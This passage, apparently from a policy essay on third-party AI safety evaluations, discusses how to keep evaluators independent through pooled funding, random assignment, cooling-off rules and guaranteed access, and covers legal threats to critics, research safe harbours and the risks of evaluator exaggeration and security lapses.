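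A more basic difference is that the engineering colleges could check the auditor's number by putting a probe in the same chimney, but there is no equivalent check for a judgement that a company's safety evidence is weak. The colleges' method would therefore suit disputes over facts and scores better than disputes over what they mean. Gujarat's factories also faced closure if they refused an audit, whereas most AI developers can still refuse.

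### Pooled money, assigned evaluators and guaranteed access

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a fund similar to Gujarat's central fund. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

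Four companies contributing the minimum would give the fund $40 million, enough for more than 60 limited audits even at the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. The supply of qualified evaluators would probably limit the number of audits before money did.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. This is practical but awkward, because the forum's members are the companies that the assessors would examine. The nonprofit would take advice from both industry and civil society. It would need firm rules to prevent contributors from influencing its choice of assessors, or the companies would collectively regain the power that each had given up.

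They would also rotate assessors after a set period. In Gujarat, the three-year limit didn't keep audits honest, probably because each factory could choose another lenient firm. Rotation is more likely to help if someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

Random assignment needs several capable evaluators. With only two, a developer could guess which it would get and build ties with both. A developer might also have a good reason to reject a particular evaluator, such as poor security or a staff member who recently worked for a competitor. It could be allowed to reject one candidate if it published its reasons, and the fund would then draw another name.

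Having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the work would be useful even if evaluators were not assigned at random. If an evaluator softened ten findings and an overseer independently had a one-in-five chance of checking each, the chance of checking at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first. It might also honestly reach a different judgement, so the overseer should look for a pattern of leniency before accusing anyone.

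An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the company they're examining, where the pay is usually much higher. Koivula and Tlaie list this among the risks to independence, along with shares that former company employees can't yet sell. US law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing. If a member of the audit team takes a top executive or finance job at the client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

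A similar cooling-off period would make it harder for AI evaluators to recruit, since a researcher might not want to give up a year of job offers from the best-paying companies in the field. Barnes has said that those companies' salaries already constrain METR's hiring. It might be enough to apply the rule to people who led an assessment, and to require everyone else to stop working on a company's evaluation once they start discussing a job there.

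Guaranteed access is probably the most valuable remedy for an evaluator that takes no fees. A contract could promise the same access for the next two assessments, whatever the first one found, and let the developer end it early only for a stated reason such as a security breach. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next invitation. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. A contract can't protect the evaluator once the developer declines to renew it, but a law could.

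Publishing more evidence would help outsiders notice an evaluator that had become too friendly with the developer. Cotra argues that if evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, scientists can tell which of them are competent and hard-hitting. She cites METR's investigation at OpenAI as an imperfect example, since METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. This check is weaker when a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in the autumn.

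### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Evaluators can test public models without asking the developer for special access, but they usually have to accept its terms of service. Those terms may forbid automated data collection or attempts to get past safeguards, which an evaluation may require. If an evaluator breaks the terms, the developer can suspend the evaluator's account or sue for breach of contract.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, tried this against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticised it for leaving disinformation on its platform. X claimed that CCDH had violated its terms of service by scraping posts, or copying them automatically, according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X also accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, but didn't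 sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's claims were false.

A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, about eight months after X filed it. The judge wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X appealed, and it's unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

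The decision is encouraging for outside evaluators because a company will find it harder to claim damage to its reputation as a loss caused by a breach of contract. But it came from a single trial court, which relied partly on a California law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. It would also help an evaluator working inside a company much less, because CCDH had accepted standard website terms, while an embedded evaluator has negotiated and signed a confidentiality agreement. If an embedded evaluator published a trade secret, the company would have a much stronger case.

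A critic can also face suits in several countries. X sued the watchdog Media Matters in Ireland over an article it called defamatory, and a California judge blocked the suit. In December 2025, an appeals court lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the case to move to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The appeals court didn't decide whether the article was defamatory.

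The country where a defamation case is heard can matter a great deal to an evaluator defending a contested finding. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher knew this or acted recklessly. In Ireland, a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it. An AI evaluator might have to prove its finding with records that its contract forbids it to disclose. Evaluators should therefore insist on a clause that lets them use confidential evidence in closed court proceedings.

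A subpoena can put pressure on a critic who isn't being sued. During its litigation with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home, and that it demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

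OpenAI was entitled to look for relevant evidence, and a court can narrow a demand that goes too far. But a small organisation still has to pay a lawyer to ask the court to narrow it. Employees may also decide not to confide in an evaluator if they think the company could obtain the messages.

### What a safe harbour would cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In 2024, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed two for AI research. Companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

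The promise about accounts may matter more day to day. Suing a researcher attracts attention, whereas an automated system can close an account without anyone at the company knowing it belonged to an evaluator. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent organisations such as universities could vet researchers, so that companies couldn't favour the friendly ones.

Under Anthropic's bug bounty, the company decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, so its promise to protect researchers is least reliable when a finding angers the company most. A neutral reviewer would be better. A voluntary promise also binds only the company that makes it, and the company can withdraw it for future research. Lawmakers could give researchers more lasting protection by making good-faith testing a defence against claims under terms of service.

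### Alarming findings and careless evaluators

Evaluators have their own reasons to shade a finding, sometimes against the developer. An alarming result is more likely to attract journalists, invitations to testify and donations from people who already worry about AI. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and its donors presumably take that possibility seriously. If evaluators kept reporting that the danger was small, some donors might give their money elsewhere. A firm that sells security, as Cathedral does, has an even more direct interest in finding its target insecure.

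METR's published record doesn't fit especially well with the worry that evaluators exaggerate. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, and it left unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report*. But METR is a single organisation with an unusually strong interest in keeping companies' trust. An evaluator that never expected a company to give it access would have less to lose by exaggerating.

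The remedies for leniency can also catch exaggeration. An overseer that re-tests a sample of findings can detect overstated problems as well as missed ones, and a pooled fund could stop hiring evaluators that exaggerate. Rewarding evaluators for the number of problems they find would be a mistake. It would be much better for the fund to pay a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat did.

Developers also have good reason to fear carelessness by evaluators, such as the configuration mistake at Irregular. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a similar attack on an evaluator holding a company's unreleased model could do serious damage.

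A developer should therefore be able to set security requirements, remove an evaluator that breaks them and recover the cost of a leak. It should also be able to sue an evaluator that knowingly publishes a false accusation. A contract can allow all of this without giving the developer power over an honest finding, as long as it lists the grounds for ending access and an unfavourable conclusion isn't one of them. If the developer ends access over a breach, someone outside both organisations should check that the breach was real, because a company that dislikes a report can easily start looking for security mistakes.
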